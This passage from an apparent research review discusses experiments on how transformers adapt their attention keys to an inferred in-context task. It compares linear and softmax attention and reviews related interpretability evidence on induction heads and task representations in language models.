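The loss was generally large when the donor's path separated early from the target's and the patch also started early. Patches that came from nearby leaves or started late had no visible effect. As a control, the researchers patched in keys from new prompts with the target's own $\theta$, which also did not increase the loss. The network's keys therefore depend on the inferred task and not on the particular examples in the prompt.

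The patching results are convincing evidence that this dependence is useful because A also does better than the best fixed strategy found. Patching alone would not show this. A network could reverse the sign of its second measurement whenever the first was positive, then undo the reversal in its decoder. Inserting the wrong keys would harm that network too, even though it gains nothing from adapting.

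### Ordinary linear and softmax attention

The constrained architecture forces the feedforward blocks to set the keys, so it cannot show that they would do so in an ordinary transformer. In the revised version of their paper, Raj and Reddy therefore repeated the comparison using conventional attention layers. They kept the heads one-dimensional, but the layers could now overwrite the tokens, and the feedforward blocks acted on the whole residual stream at every position.

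With linear attention, neither depth nor feedforward blocks helped on the Gaussian prior. On the tree prior, the deep model again began to outperform the one-layer model near a budget of three. The losses were higher than in the constrained models, perhaps partly because these networks trained for only 4,000 steps. The advantage of depth is also less specific evidence for the layer-by-layer theory here, because from the second layer onward the deep model can pool nonlinear features of the examples, which the one-layer model cannot do.

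There was no separate key matrix for each prompt, so in the patching experiment Raj and Reddy replaced each token's key instead, using the same inputs $x_j$ in the donor and target prompts. The loss again grew with the distance between the leaves, and late patches had no effect.

This version of the test is weaker because the keys can contain labels. Linear attention multiplies keys by values, so a head can measure $\theta$ equally well with the label in the key and the input in the value, or the reverse. Inserting the donor's keys would then insert the donor's labels, and the network would measure the donor's $\theta$. The loss would therefore grow with the distance between the leaves even if the network always measured the same directions. The original experiment avoids this problem because it replaces only the matrix and applies it to the target's own tokens.

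The researchers also trained softmax versions on the tree prior, and the deep model again performed better. But one-dimensional heads don't limit softmax attention in the same way. Suppose three tokens have keys −1, 0 and 1 and values $a$, $b$ and $c$. For a query $q$, a linear head outputs $q(c-a)/3$, so every query receives a multiple of the same number. A softmax head outputs nearly $c$ when $q$ is large and positive, nearly $a$ when $q$ is large and negative, and the average of all three values when $q=0$. Different queries can therefore retrieve different information through the same head.

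This ability matters most when a task depends on a particular token. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) proves that softmax attention can reach the lowest possible error on regression tasks where the relevant information is at a single location in the context, while linear attention cannot.

In the regression task, however, softmax and linear heads may differ much less. Boursier and Boyer use the limit of long contexts with Gaussian tokens, where all queries to a softmax head again rely on the same pooled numbers. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) proves a similar equivalence between softmax and linear heads in its own setting. This could explain why the softmax results looked so similar, although the explanation may hold only for the first layer, since the tokens need not remain Gaussian after it. The softmax experiment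 is evidence that depth helps on the tree prior, but it does not test the theory's claim about a fixed budget.

### Evidence from language models

The constrained experiments show that gradient descent can produce adaptive inference when it helps with the task and the architecture allows it. They do not show how often language models work this way. Nobody appears to have independently replicated the experiments yet or tested the theory directly on natural-language tasks. Shen and colleagues' objection to the gradient-descent experiments also applies here, because Raj and Reddy trained and tested their models on the same kind of prompts. Text contains many kinds of structure, and nobody has established that its tasks form trees like the one in this experiment.

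The closest evidence from real language models concerns induction heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built sequences from chunks that contain the same tokens in different orders, such as "b c a" and "c b a". After "c", the next token is "a" in one chunk and "b" in the other, so a head that attends equally to every token that has followed "c" cannot predict which one comes next. In three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the right earlier chunk, but those in earlier layers did not.

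Other heads supplied the information for this choice. Saanum and colleagues trained linear probes to tell from a head's output whether the current chunk was the same as the previous one. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, they then ablated one head whose probe was more than 90% accurate. An induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose those from the right chunk. Ablating all heads with high probe accuracy also made the models' predictions much less accurate, while ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads did much less harm.

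The researchers also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 16 English sentences, each in two versions. One sentence mentions David Chen and David Lee, says that the speaker needed the person with the three-letter surname, and ends with "so I called David". Induction heads in later layers that had adapted on the artificial sequences attended more to the correct continuation, here "Lee", than to "Chen", while induction heads in early layers attended about equally to both.

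These findings support the general idea that later attention depends on what earlier layers have inferred about the context, but the mechanism and the order differ. Attention heads, not feedforward blocks, appear to provide the routing information, and the induction heads select particular tokens instead of averaging over all of them. Information about small chunks was available in earlier layers than information about the larger patterns they form, whereas the adaptive strategy on the tree starts with the coarsest distinction.

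Few-shot prompts provide another partial parallel. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* found that links between examples shift the attention of function-vector heads towards the clear examples, which changes how much each example counts. In Raj and Reddy's theory, however, all examples keep the same weight, and only the information the network takes from them changes.

The shared workspace, in which every position of the constrained model holds the same task information, is also an idealisation. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for vectors that can transfer a task to a run without the full prompt. Such vectors formed only at certain tokens and did not improve steadily as the context grew, although the identity of the task could be decoded throughout. A language model could still refine task information across layers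 at the few positions where it forms a usable vector.

Tabular foundation models may be a better place to look for the mechanism. These transformers predict missing entries of a table from its other rows, whose order usually carries no information, as the theory requires. *Is One Layer Enough?* examines six of them and finds distinct stages of inference but also considerable redundancy between layers, which suggests repeated refinement. This redundancy is compatible with adaptive measurement, because a single layer applied repeatedly could make a different measurement each time as the workspace it reads changes.

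Researchers could also constrain language models themselves. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains language models in which most weights are zero. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with a similar training loss, and ablating them severely impaired performance. The paper also trains linear maps, called bridges, between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. Such bridges might let researchers test in an ordinary model a mechanism first found in a constrained one. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) is closer to Raj and Reddy's design because it separates token-based computations from context-based ones, much as their design separates $z_i$ from $p_\ell$. In a language model built this way, patching only the contextual part between prompts with related and unrelated tasks would test adaptive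 routing without transferring the examples' labels.
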